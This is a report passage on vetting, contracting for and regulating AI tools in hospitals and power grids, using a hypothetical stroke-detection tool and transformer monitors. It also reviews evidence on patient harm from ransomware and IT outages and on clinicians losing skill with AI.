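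Protection for patients is weakest in the last row. A stroke that the software misses looks like any other missed stroke unless someone compares the software's results with the final diagnoses, and none of these rules clearly requires a hospital to do that for every tool it uses.

### Binding rules and how fast they age

MITRE's review found that voluntary guidance has a poor record. Price competition is one likely reason. A supplier that spends an extra year testing its model against poisoned data will charge more than a rival that doesn't, and a small hospital can't tell the two products apart. A legal minimum removes the rival's price advantage. It also gives regulators a simple penalty, since a maker that ignores section 524B can't get its device authorised.

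Detailed rules, however, can quickly become outdated. NERC's standards give a grid operator 35 days to check for a patch and another 35 to install it or plan another protection. That looks long if, as Simonovich argues, AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes. Lawmakers are also slow. CIRCIA has produced no reporting duty in more than four years, and the AI Act's requirements were delayed by 12 to 16 months before they applied to anyone. Compliance also costs money that organisations could spend on staff. The US health department estimated that its HIPAA revision would cost about $9 billion in the first year.

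One compromise is to put a broad duty in the law and leave the details to documents that officials can change more easily. Section 524B and the FDA's guidance follow this pattern. The UK bill would similarly let ministers update requirements without a new act, although TRT World's *New law seeks to forge Britain’s digital shield* (2025) notes concern that this gives them too much power. Broad duties are also vague, and a hospital told to take "appropriate" measures may not learn what that means until after an incident.

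This compromise suits technical controls, such as patch intervals and defences against poisoning, because the attacks keep changing. For fallback planning, lawmakers could require every hospital to show, in a yearly drill, that it can find and treat urgent cases with its diagnostic AI switched off. The drill would take up staff time, but the rule would need little rewriting when models or attackers changed. None of the laws described here contains such a requirement.

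## How can a buyer vet the security of an AI system?

The law requires some suppliers to show that a product is accurate and that they can patch it. A hospital or grid operator still has to find out whether the product suits its own scanners or substations, whether staff can switch it off safely, and what the supplier will do when something goes wrong.

For hospitals, the most detailed advice is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The voluntary guide has seven phases, from deciding whether to buy AI to replacing it years later. In its 15 April announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the council acknowledged that hospitals find it difficult to verify suppliers' security, data practices and models.

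### Does the hospital need the tool?

Suppose a 300-bed hospital scans the brain arteries of 1,500 patients with suspected stroke a year, or about four a day. About 150 of the scans show a blockage in a large artery. A specialist can often remove the blockage, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. A company offers software that examines each scan and alerts the specialist's phone if it finds a likely blockage.

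The council wants hospitals to define the problem and consider solutions without AI before they assess any supplier. Suppose scans take an average of 40 minutes to reach the specialist at night because they wait for a radiologist who covers several sites. The scanner technician could phone the specialist about every suspected stroke. At four calls a day, this would add little work. But a specialist who covers six such hospitals would get 24 calls a day, mostly about patients without a blockage, and software that filters them starts to look worthwhile.

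The council's template has spaces for a baseline, a target and a timeframe. The hospital might write "from 40 minutes to 20 within six months".

Next, the hospital rates the tool's potential impact as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating determines how much checking follows. The council gives AI-driven triage as an example of high impact, and decision support as an example of medium impact if a clinician makes the final decision. A stroke detector fits both descriptions, and the council says to use the higher rating in such cases.

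The guide also has a scoring method, with 0 to 3 points for each of five factors. The stroke detector might get 3 for patient safety, 2 for its influence on decisions, 1 for autonomy, 2 for the sensitivity of its data and 1 for the risk of bias. The total of 9 is just enough for a high rating.

Adding up points is crude, because a tool that could kill someone but scores zero on everything else gets only 3 out of 15, which counts as low. To prevent this, the council lists triggers that make a tool critical whatever its score. One trigger is that a failure could cause severe harm or death, as a missed stroke could. The council rates the stroke detector as high-impact in its example, but under this trigger the tool is critical.

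The hospital shouldn't spend long deciding how to label the tool. It can apply the controls for high-impact tools, which include a bias assessment and a tested fallback, and add independent validation from the controls for critical tools. The council expects a downtime plan for every tool, even low-impact ones.

### Questions for the supplier

The guide contains 101 questions: seven for the department that wants the tool, 25 general ones for the supplier and 69 about AI. Some of them overlap. A supplier can answer most of them with a reassuring paragraph, so the hospital should concentrate on questions where a good product and a bad one would produce different evidence. For the stroke detector, these might include:

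- **How did you test the model?** A useful answer gives the number of blockages in the test, the hospitals and makes of scanner involved, and the results for each. "Over 90% accurate" is nearly worthless, because software that never raised an alert would be right about 90% of this hospital's scans.
- **What happens when the tool fails?** The supplier should be able to demonstrate how staff find out that the tool never examined a scan.
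- **Which outside models and services do you use?** The answer should name each company and explain what happens if its service stops.
- **What has gone wrong before?** The council suggests asking about model failures, bias incidents and recalls as well as break-ins. A supplier with hundreds of customers and no incidents at all may not be looking for them.

The council also recommends contacting existing customers. A hospital with the same scanners is probably the most informative, and the buyer should try to find one without relying on the supplier's list of references.

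### What to put in the contract

The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers standard software contracts insufficient for AI and provides sample clauses. Its figures are examples to negotiate from. The right-hand column lists points the hospital would still have to settle.

| Subject | The council's example | What the hospital should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 30 days' notice, release notes and a trial in a test system; the hospital can delay or reject an update | Whether the supplier will keep supporting the old version |
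| Security patches | 72 hours | Whether this means notice before a patch or a deadline for issuing one |
| Rollback | The supplier helps restore the previous version if an update causes trouble | How quickly, including at weekends |
| Accuracy | An agreed minimum, and notice within 48 hours if performance falls too far | The minimum, the permitted fall and how to measure both |
| Availability | 99.9% each month, excluding scheduled maintenance | Whether maintenance can take place at night, when the hospital most needs the tool |
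| Withdrawal of the product | At least 12 to 18 months' notice, with security support during the transition | What happens if another company withdraws a model that the product depends on |
| End of the contract | Data returned within 30 days, and up to 40 hours' help with moving to a replacement | Whether the log of past alerts comes back in a usable format |

The guide is ambiguous about the 72-hour figure for patches. In the main text, it is a period of advance notice, but the sample clauses also mention issuing emergency patches within 72 hours. If a supplier must give three days' notice before installing a patch, attackers have three more days to exploit the flaw.

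The right to reject an update may also give a hospital less control than it seems to. A supplier that runs one version in the cloud for all its customers can't easily keep an old one running for a single hospital. If the supplier won't agree to do so, the hospital can only accept the new version or switch the tool off.

The sample liability clause caps what the supplier has to pay, except for data breaches, intellectual property, gross negligence and privacy violations. The exceptions don't include harm to patients from an inaccurate model, although the council warns in the same clause against capping damages for such harm inappropriately. If a hospital copies the clause, the cap could therefore limit what the supplier pays when the model misses a stroke.

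The Health Sector Coordinating Council is also inconsistent about how soon a supplier should report an incident. The April guide suggests 24 to 48 hours for security incidents in one place, but two hours for critical incidents and 24 for others in another. The guide's privacy terms allow two days for AI incidents involving patient data. The council's May governance guide sets an outer limit of 72 hours for data breaches, and the same limit for compromised models where the law or the contract requires notice.

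A two-hour clause would satisfy both guides, but a hospital that copies the 72-hour limit gets much weaker protection. While waiting 72 hours for notice, this hospital would scan about 12 more patients with a compromised tool, and one of them would probably have a blockage. It should ask for two hours' notice of anything that could make the tool miss strokes, and can accept a day or two for other incidents.

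The contract should also define when the notification period starts. OpenAI recorded the Australian Medicare breach internally four weeks before it told the agency, so a period that begins only when the supplier finishes investigating may offer little protection. The hospital could ask for the period to start when the supplier first has reason to suspect a problem.

### Testing on the hospital's own scans

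The council recommends testing a model on local data, because it may perform worse on that data than in the supplier's tests. The hospital can do this before any patient depends on the tool. It could run the software on 200 archived scans with a confirmed blockage, about 16 months' worth, and 800 without one.

Suppose the supplier advertises a sensitivity of 95%, but the tool finds only 180 of the 200 blockages, or 90%. Its true sensitivity at this hospital is plausibly between 85% and 93%, so the tool almost certainly does worse there than advertised. If the hospital had tested only 20 blockages and the tool had found 18, the plausible range would be 70% to 97%, which is consistent with the supplier's claim but also with a tool that misses about 30% of blockages.

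The 800 other scans show how often the tool raises false alerts. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, the hospital can expect about 135 false alerts a year, as many as true ones. A specialist might accept one false alert every two or three days.

The hospital should set its pass mark before it sees the results, so that nobody is tempted to adjust it. It should also make sure that the supplier didn't train the model on any of the test scans. It should use the final diagnosis to decide whether a scan counts as a blockage, because the first radiologist may have made the same mistakes as the software.

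The council wants hospitals' acceptance tests to cover accuracy, how the tool handles missing data, whether staff can overrule it, and whether the previous version can be restored. It then suggests starting with a few users or one department.

The tests have to continue after the purchase, because updates often reset a customer's settings to the supplier's defaults. An update to the stroke detector might restore an old alert threshold, or an old phone list that sends alerts to a specialist who has left. The hospital can keep a copy of its settings, compare it with the system's settings after each update, and send a test alert to the specialist on duty.

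### What a grid operator should ask for

For grid operators, the closest equivalent is in the 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, where CISA and its partners recommend a short list of demands to make of any supplier that builds AI into its equipment. Suppose a utility wants to buy 40 transformer monitors that sound an alarm when a transformer overheats and use AI to estimate when it will fail. The second and third columns below are hypothetical.

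| What to demand | What the utility could write in its tender | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features | A list of every function that uses AI and what it can change | Compare the list with how the monitor behaves on a test bench |
| A list of software components, and where the models run | The company and country that host each model | Record all the monitor's network connections for a week |
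| Operation without a constant internet connection | Alarms work offline indefinitely, and AI estimates for at least 30 days | Disconnect a monitor for 30 days |
| Operator control over AI features | Staff can turn the AI off on site, without the supplier's help | Turn it off, heat the sensor and confirm that the alarm still sounds |
| Notice of bad advice or wrong actions by the AI | Notice within 24 hours of discovery | Ask for past notices and speak to other customers |
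| Limits on the use of operational data | No training on the utility's data without written consent | Mostly by contract, though network records show how much data leaves |

Control over the AI features is probably the most valuable of these. If staff can't turn the AI off separately, a utility that stops trusting it has to disconnect the whole monitor and lose the ordinary temperature alarm too. The tender should define "off" carefully, because a supplier might only hide the AI's estimates from the screen while the model continues to run and send data to the cloud.

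The demand for notice of bad advice is unusual because suppliers' notices normally cover security flaws that an attacker could exploit. This one would also cover a model that underestimates the wear on one type of transformer. Silent failures like this are hard to detect at a single site, but a supplier with thousands of monitors may notice a pattern.

For general security, CISA and its partners refer buyers to *Secure by Demand*, their January 2025 guide for operators choosing digital products for operational technology. Its 12 considerations include strong authentication, secure default settings, logging included in the basic product, and the owner's freedom to maintain the equipment without depending on the manufacturer. A 2024 guide with the same main title, from CISA and the FBI, lists questions for buyers of ordinary business software to ask.

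*Secure by Demand* would help the utility reject a monitor that arrives with the same password on every unit. It wouldn't help much with a monitor that is secure but gives bad estimates, so the utility needs the AI guidance as well. Neither document sets pass marks, so the utility has to decide for itself whether a monitor that works offline for a week is good enough.

### What an AIBOM can and can't reveal

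An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a supplier's list of the models, data sources, software and outside services in an AI product. In its governance guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends requiring one for every high-risk or critical-risk system, with a new edition for each major release. It should include:

- any general-purpose model that the product builds on, with its version and provider
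- a summary of where the data for further training came from, including the countries and the basis for patients' consent
- software libraries and their versions
- outside services that the product calls, and the companies that host it or process its data
- known limitations, ways it can fail, and patients on whom staff shouldn't use it

An AIBOM is most useful when someone discovers a problem in a component. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a hospital with a complete set of AIBOMs could have searched them for models from that platform and contacted only the suppliers concerned. Without them, it would have had to ask every AI supplier whether its products used such models, and some might not have known.

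An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what went into a system but doesn't show whether those components are sound. It can record that the training scans came from four hospitals in Spain without showing that someone mislabelled 300 of them. It can give the model's version but not its accuracy on another hospital's scanners. The buyer also can't easily confirm that the list is complete, because a supplier may not know what its own suppliers used.

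Suppliers may also refuse to describe their training data, saying it is proprietary. The council lets each hospital decide how detailed a summary it needs. For the stroke detector, a reasonable minimum would be the number of scans, the countries and years they came from, the makes of scanner and the patients' age range, none of which would let a competitor copy the model.

A tender should spell out what an AI system's component list must contain, because the term has no settled meaning. According to CISA and its partners, the minimum contents of a software component list are the same for AI as for any other software, though a G7 working group has discussed adding more. A supplier could therefore meet a request for a standard component list without mentioning training data.

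### Standards that a tender can cite

Citing a published standard saves the buyer from writing every requirement itself and lets suppliers prepare one set of evidence for many customers. Because a consultant can compare a product with almost any document, a buyer choosing a standard learns more by checking whether independent assessors issue a recognised certificate for it.

| Document | What it covers | Status | Independent assessment |
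|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | 13 principles, from design to disposal | Voluntary | Possible, but there is no official certificate |
| ETSI EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI | A baseline of security requirements, based on the UK code | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Well suited to it, but certification isn't yet routine |
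| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks | Voluntary; NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 | No certificate |
| NIST's profile for AI in critical infrastructure | How infrastructure operators can apply NIST's AI risk framework | Voluntary; NIST began work on it in 2026 | No certificate |
| US federal rules for buying AI (2025) | Contract terms on data, performance and dependence on one supplier | Binding on federal agencies, with some exceptions | None for the AI itself, though independent assessors check many of the cloud services that agencies use |
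| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Voluntary | Yes, but the certificate covers the organisation's management system and not the product |

The ETSI standard is probably the best choice for most tenders. Its provisions are specific enough for a buyer to ask the supplier how it meets each one and what evidence it has. The UK code has much the same content, and the government's implementation guide gives worked scenarios that may help a buyer without specialist staff.

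NIST's profiles help an organisation set priorities, so a supplier's claim that it "complies with the NIST profile" means little unless the supplier lists what it has done. A buyer citing either one should also specify the edition, since drafts change.

The federal purchasing rules don't bind private hospitals, but they apply to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. One rule requires contracts to bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. A private hospital can ask for the same term, and a supplier that has already accepted it for a federal customer will find it harder to claim that the term is impossible.

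Until January 2026, US government agencies had to get software suppliers to state in writing that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office then withdrew that requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needs.

### How much can a buyer verify?

A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy on its own scans, watch the tool's network connections, and find out what happens when someone unplugs it. The hospital usually can't inspect the training data, look for a hidden fault in the model, or see who has administrator access at the supplier. It has to rely on the supplier or a third party for those checks.

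**Questionnaires** are cheap, but they rely on suppliers to assess themselves. The best evidence that the answers are informative comes from ordinary cybersecurity. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared organisations' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims. Those that reported hardening their systems, for instance by removing unneeded features and accounts, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. The hardening may not be the cause, since careful organisations tend to do many things well. Organisations also risk losing their cover if they lie to an insurer, so their answers may be more honest than those a supplier gives a buyer.

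**Certificates** are better because an outsider has checked something. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor tests a company's security controls over several months. The buyer has to check which systems the auditor examined, because a report on the supplier's cloud servers may not cover the team that trains the model. HITRUST, whose certification is widely used in US health care, reported that 0.59% of certified environments had a breach in 2024. That rate is low, but HITRUST sells the certificate, and the figure doesn't show how many breaches similar uncertified companies had.

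**Penetration tests** can find weaknesses that a questionnaire would miss. But each test covers one version of the product at one time, and the testers usually look for a way into the servers, so a clean report doesn't rule out a poisoned model. The buyer should ask what the testers tried and whether the supplier fixed what they found.

**Independent evaluation** is the strongest check on accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from the patient-record company Epic on about 38,500 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A hospital could use the same method to detect some kinds of tampering as well as unintentional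 errors, though the study wasn't about security.

Nobody knows whether any of these methods predicts AI incidents specifically, because there is no reliable count of incidents among vetted and unvetted products. Until better evidence exists, buyers should prioritize what they can test directly. A hospital with 60 hours for vetting would probably learn more by spending 40 of them running the system on archived scans and checking what happens when its server is unplugged than by reading a vendor's 94 written answers.

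The council favours a more thorough approach, and buyers should know who wrote its advice. Ed Gaudet, who co-led both guides, works for Censinet, which sells software for assessing suppliers' risks. Long questionnaires and continuous monitoring of suppliers create demand for that software. Employees of device makers, including Philips and BD, also contributed to both guides, and a Google employee co-led the governance guide.

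These interests don't make the advice wrong. Another co-lead of both guides works for a hospital group, and a hospital can follow most of the recommendations with a spreadsheet. But the council gives no evidence that hospitals using the full questionnaire have fewer incidents, so a hospital without the staff for it needn't assume that using a shorter one is negligent.

### When the hospital is too small to negotiate

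A group with 30 hospitals can refuse to buy until a supplier accepts its terms, but a 25-bed rural hospital often has to take the standard contract or go without. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists one-sided contracts and suppliers that won't sign a hospital's privacy agreement among the sector's current problems. It advises small hospitals to concentrate on a minimum set of questions, which saves work but doesn't give them more bargaining power.

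Small hospitals also have trouble collecting enough cases for testing. One that sees 15 blockages a year would need more than 13 years to collect 200. Ten such hospitals could reach 200 by pooling 16 months of archived scans. They could also negotiate one contract through a purchasing group or state hospital association. They should still report results separately for each make of scanner, because a good average could hide a failure at one site.

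A hospital that can't get every term it wants should ask first for prompt notice of incidents, a ban on training with its data and the right to leave without a large penalty. It can make up for some missing terms itself. If the supplier won't promise to restore an old version, for example, the hospital can prepare to switch the tool off after a bad update. It can also keep the technician's phone call to the specialist as a working alternative without the supplier's permission.

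### When many products depend on one company

A buyer can vet each supplier carefully and still depend on a single company that all of them rely on. A hospital's stroke detector, note-drafting assistant and appointment chatbot may come from three suppliers that use the same cloud service. Suppose two of these tools are each unavailable 0.1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If the shared cloud service causes every failure, that rises to nearly nine hours.

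The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends recording which model, cloud service and supplier each product relies on, then working out what would happen if each one failed. The same exercise would help a utility whose demand-forecasting and maintenance software run in one data centre.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it had no way to check nationality on that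 scale. Its other models remained available.

The two models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

Buyers could learn little from the order about how to avoid a repeat. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government hadn't published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called it a "standardless export letter". Without a published standard, suppliers and their customers can't judge which model might be subject to the next order.

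The stroke detector would probably have kept working, because such devices don't use generative AI. A note-drafting assistant built on Fable 5 would have stopped. Its supplier could have switched it to an older Anthropic model the same evening, but might not have tested the assistant's prompts on that model. In that case, the hospital would have had to choose between using an untested assistant and going without one.

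The council's example terms would have been little help. A supplier can't keep a promise of 12 months' notice if a government cuts off the model it depends on. The governance guide allows 30 days for reporting a change in the supply chain, so the supplier could have told the hospital on 10 July, nine days after the original model came back, and still met the deadline. A better contract would require same-day notice, bar the supplier from switching models without telling the hospital, and name an alternative that the supplier has already tested.

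In 2025, CISA and its partners warned infrastructure operators that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government against a customer's interests. That warning applies to American suppliers when the buyer is a utility in Australia or a hospital in Germany. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes an unnamed industry source who expected customers abroad to find it harder to commit to American AI.

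Running a model on the buyer's own computers prevents a supplier from cutting it off remotely, but the buyer has to secure and patch it. Using a second AI supplier also reduces dependence on any one supplier, though it nearly doubles the vetting work, and both suppliers may use the same cloud. A fallback without AI avoids these shared dependencies, provided enough staff are available and still know how to do the work.

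## What happens to patient care when the technology is taken away?

Most evidence on how patients fare when hospital technology fails comes from hospitals that lost many of their computers at once. Those hospitals lost records, test results and access to scans, so they faced far more disruption than a hospital would if only its stroke-detection AI stopped working. Researchers have measured the effects of losing AI alone much less often. Those effects depend on whether the clinicians who take over have kept up their skills, and whether they were as accurate as the AI to begin with.

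### One bad update and a month of ransomware

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports which hospital services stopped responding, based on scans of hospitals' internet addresses that the researchers were already running to detect ransomware. Of 2,232 US hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed signs of disruption. The researchers looked up 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as viewing scans or monitoring a fetus.

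Most of the outages were short. At 52 hospital organisations, the connection that lets outside programs read patient records failed for a median of about five hours. These failures were probably not due to chance, because the scans detected 128 such failures that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

The researchers measured how computers responded to scans from outside the hospital. A system that did not respond may still have worked for doctors inside the building. The sample also consisted largely of hospitals that use Epic's record software. The 34% therefore shows how widely a single bad update can affect hospitals in one morning, but it does not measure harm to patients.

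A ransomware attack usually lasts much longer. In May 2021, one disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County for four weeks. They lost their electronic records and imaging systems and sent ambulances elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments whose own computers worked normally.

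| At the two nearby departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan for a suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes |

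Confirmed strokes more than doubled, yet the time to a scan hardly changed. The departments seem to have protected their most urgent patients while others waited longer or gave up waiting. The study had no comparison city, so a seasonal change could explain part of the increase. The number of strokes was also small.

Neighbouring hospitals could help because their computers worked. They would be less useful if a supplier's stroke software failed across the whole region, because they might lose it too.

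### Ransomware and deaths in hospital

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of ransomware attacks to claims for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier version, a working paper of the same name by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. For each attack, it compares the affected hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area.

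In the first week of a ransomware attack, patient volume fell by 17–24%, then recovered within three weeks, according to the published study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. It is important to look at these patients separately because an attacked hospital sends some new patients elsewhere, which changes how ill the patients it admits are.

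*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's estimate of 69 to 76 total deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month. The number across all patients would be higher.

Some results in the working paper make the size of the effect less certain. The estimated rise was 21% with one comparison group and 36% with another, and the lower figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients may have died in hospital instead of shortly after leaving, for instance because staff without computers took longer to arrange a move to a hospice. The extra deaths may also have been too few to detect among the larger number that occur within 30 days.

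On the other hand, the effect was larger in the 31 attacks known to have diverted ambulances or delayed care, as you would expect if the disruption caused the deaths. The length of the disruption probably matters too. The 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service (NHS) lasted less than a day, and a study cited by Dameff and colleagues found no difference in deaths.

Evidence is mixed on whether more patients die at hospitals near an attacked one. Straw and colleagues describe a study in which the share of cardiac-arrest patients at nearby hospitals who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. The patient numbers were probably tiny, since one survivor among 22 would give 4.5%. McGlave and colleagues had far more data and found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals.

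### The attack on a London laboratory supplier

Attackers can also disrupt a hospital without entering its network. On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. By 22 September the two most affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). The trusts were still postponing a few in the sixteenth week after the attack.

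The Synnovis cyber attack caused long-term or permanent damage to at least two patients, along with at least 11 cases of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports 170 cases of harm among nearly 600 safety incidents. One patient died, and the hospital trust listed "a long wait for a blood test result" among several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*.

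These counts come from incident reports, so they include only the harm that staff noticed and reported. If a postponed cancer operation shortens someone's life by a year, nobody may ever connect the two. Some of the reported incidents might have happened without the attack, and there was no comparison group to show how many. The total is more likely too low than too high.

### Which harms would carry over to an AI outage?

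Synnovis resembles an AI supplier in one respect, since hospitals depended on an outside company and could do little to repair its systems. But blood tests are harder to replace than AI that reads scans, because a radiologist can read a scan unaided and a doctor can't measure a patient's potassium without equipment.

Radiotherapy has the same problem. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes attacks on a radiotherapy company whose cloud storage served more than 40 health systems. For over a week, more than 200 people could not get their cancer treatment at one of these systems, which sent patients elsewhere in the area.

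Straw and colleagues collected 59 studies of cyberattacks on health care and 184 Reddit posts, and listed 316 harms. The list is useful because the reviewers linked many of the harms to the system that failed, but it doesn't show how often each harm occurs, and the posts are hard to verify. The table combines their findings with those of the studies above. The right-hand column is a judgement about what would happen if only a diagnostic AI tool failed.

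| What the hospital lost | Reported harm | Would it carry over to an AI outage? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Late diagnoses, cancelled transfusions and operations | No |
| Patient records | Missed allergies, late medication | No, unless the AI is part of the record system and both fail |
| Stored scans | Surgeons operating without images, missed injuries | No, if the AI only receives a copy of each scan |
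| Radiotherapy software | Interrupted cancer treatment | Only for AI that has no manual substitute |
| Capacity for the usual number of patients | Long waits, diverted ambulances | Yes, if the hospital relies on AI to get through its work |
| Quick attention to urgent cases | Late treatment of strokes and heart attacks | Yes, for triage tools, though the delay should be shorter |

Most of the worst harms are in the first four rows. The 34–38% rise in deaths is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen if a hospital lost only its bleed detector. It is more relevant to a hospital that disconnects its whole network because it can't isolate the AI.

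### Measurements with only the AI switched off

Few studies seem to have directly measured care after a diagnostic tool is switched off. One of the clearest measurements comes from *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a study of children's X-rays at an emergency department that used AI on alternate days. The researchers counted how often the emergency doctor's diagnosis had to be revised the next day.

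Without AI, 35 of 405 examinations (8.6%) needed a revision, compared with 15 of 262 (5.7%) with it. Eight of the revisions on days without AI changed the child's treatment, compared with one on days with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. A study would need about 1,200 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between revision rates of 8.6% and 5.7%. The result is compatible with the absence of AI causing about three extra errors per 100 children, but also with AI making no difference.

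The alternating schedule is a good design because it makes the two groups of patients similar. But doctors who work without AI every other day stay in practice and know in advance that they won't have it. An unexpected outage after two years of daily use could be worse. The department also caught the errors through a next-day check, which some hospitals may lack at weekends.

In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a hospital first ran a fracture tool only on nights and weekends, then full-time. The researchers found no obvious differences in treatment between the years before, during and after full implementation. This suggests that removing the tool would also change little, but yearly comparisons can easily miss a small effect.

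Real outages could be more informative if researchers studied them. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports that its tool was out of service for 14 days in 2023 after its graphics processors overloaded. The paper excludes the 3,610 examinations from that period from its analysis of turnaround times. The tool was running in parallel with ordinary care, so its absence may not have affected anyone. A similar outage in a tool that does influence care would be a natural experiment in how care changes without it.

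Trials that introduced AI give an indirect estimate of the effect of losing it, if you assume that removing a tool simply reverses its benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of these trials. In a trial at four US stroke centres, treatment started about 11 minutes sooner with software that detects blocked brain arteries and alerts the team. An outage might therefore delay a stroke patient's treatment by about 11 minutes, or more if staff had stopped phoning one another about urgent scans.

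The effect on workload could be larger. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a screening service used this saving to go from ten readers to six and the AI then failed, about 40% of each day's mammograms would go unread. Screening can usually wait a few days, but a hospital that made the same cut in emergency radiology would have trouble within hours.

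### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancer).

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the detection rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

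If AI use caused the fall in detection, doctors missed adenomas in about six more of every 100 patients they examined without AI. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, for example if doctors preferred to use AI on higher-risk patients. The researchers still found a lower rate after adjusting for some differences, but they could only adjust for factors they measured. They also compared only three months before AI's introduction with three months after, so a seasonal change or a heavier workload could have affected the result.

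A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 was more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Its percentages are for examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

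| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but the experienced ones didn't. Neither group was significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower detection rate at the end, five had a higher one and two were about the same, which looks more like chance than a general decline.

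The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a lasting fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could hide a loss of skill, and some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite Okumura and colleagues (2026), who found that detection without AI held steady over three years, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

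Timing may explain why the studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed. If they are right, the Polish result is more relevant to a sudden outage, because doctors would have been relying on the AI the day before. The first week could be the most dangerous, even if performance recovers within a few months.

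None of this shows what happens in radiology or stroke care, or to doctors who have never worked without AI and so have no earlier skill to return to.

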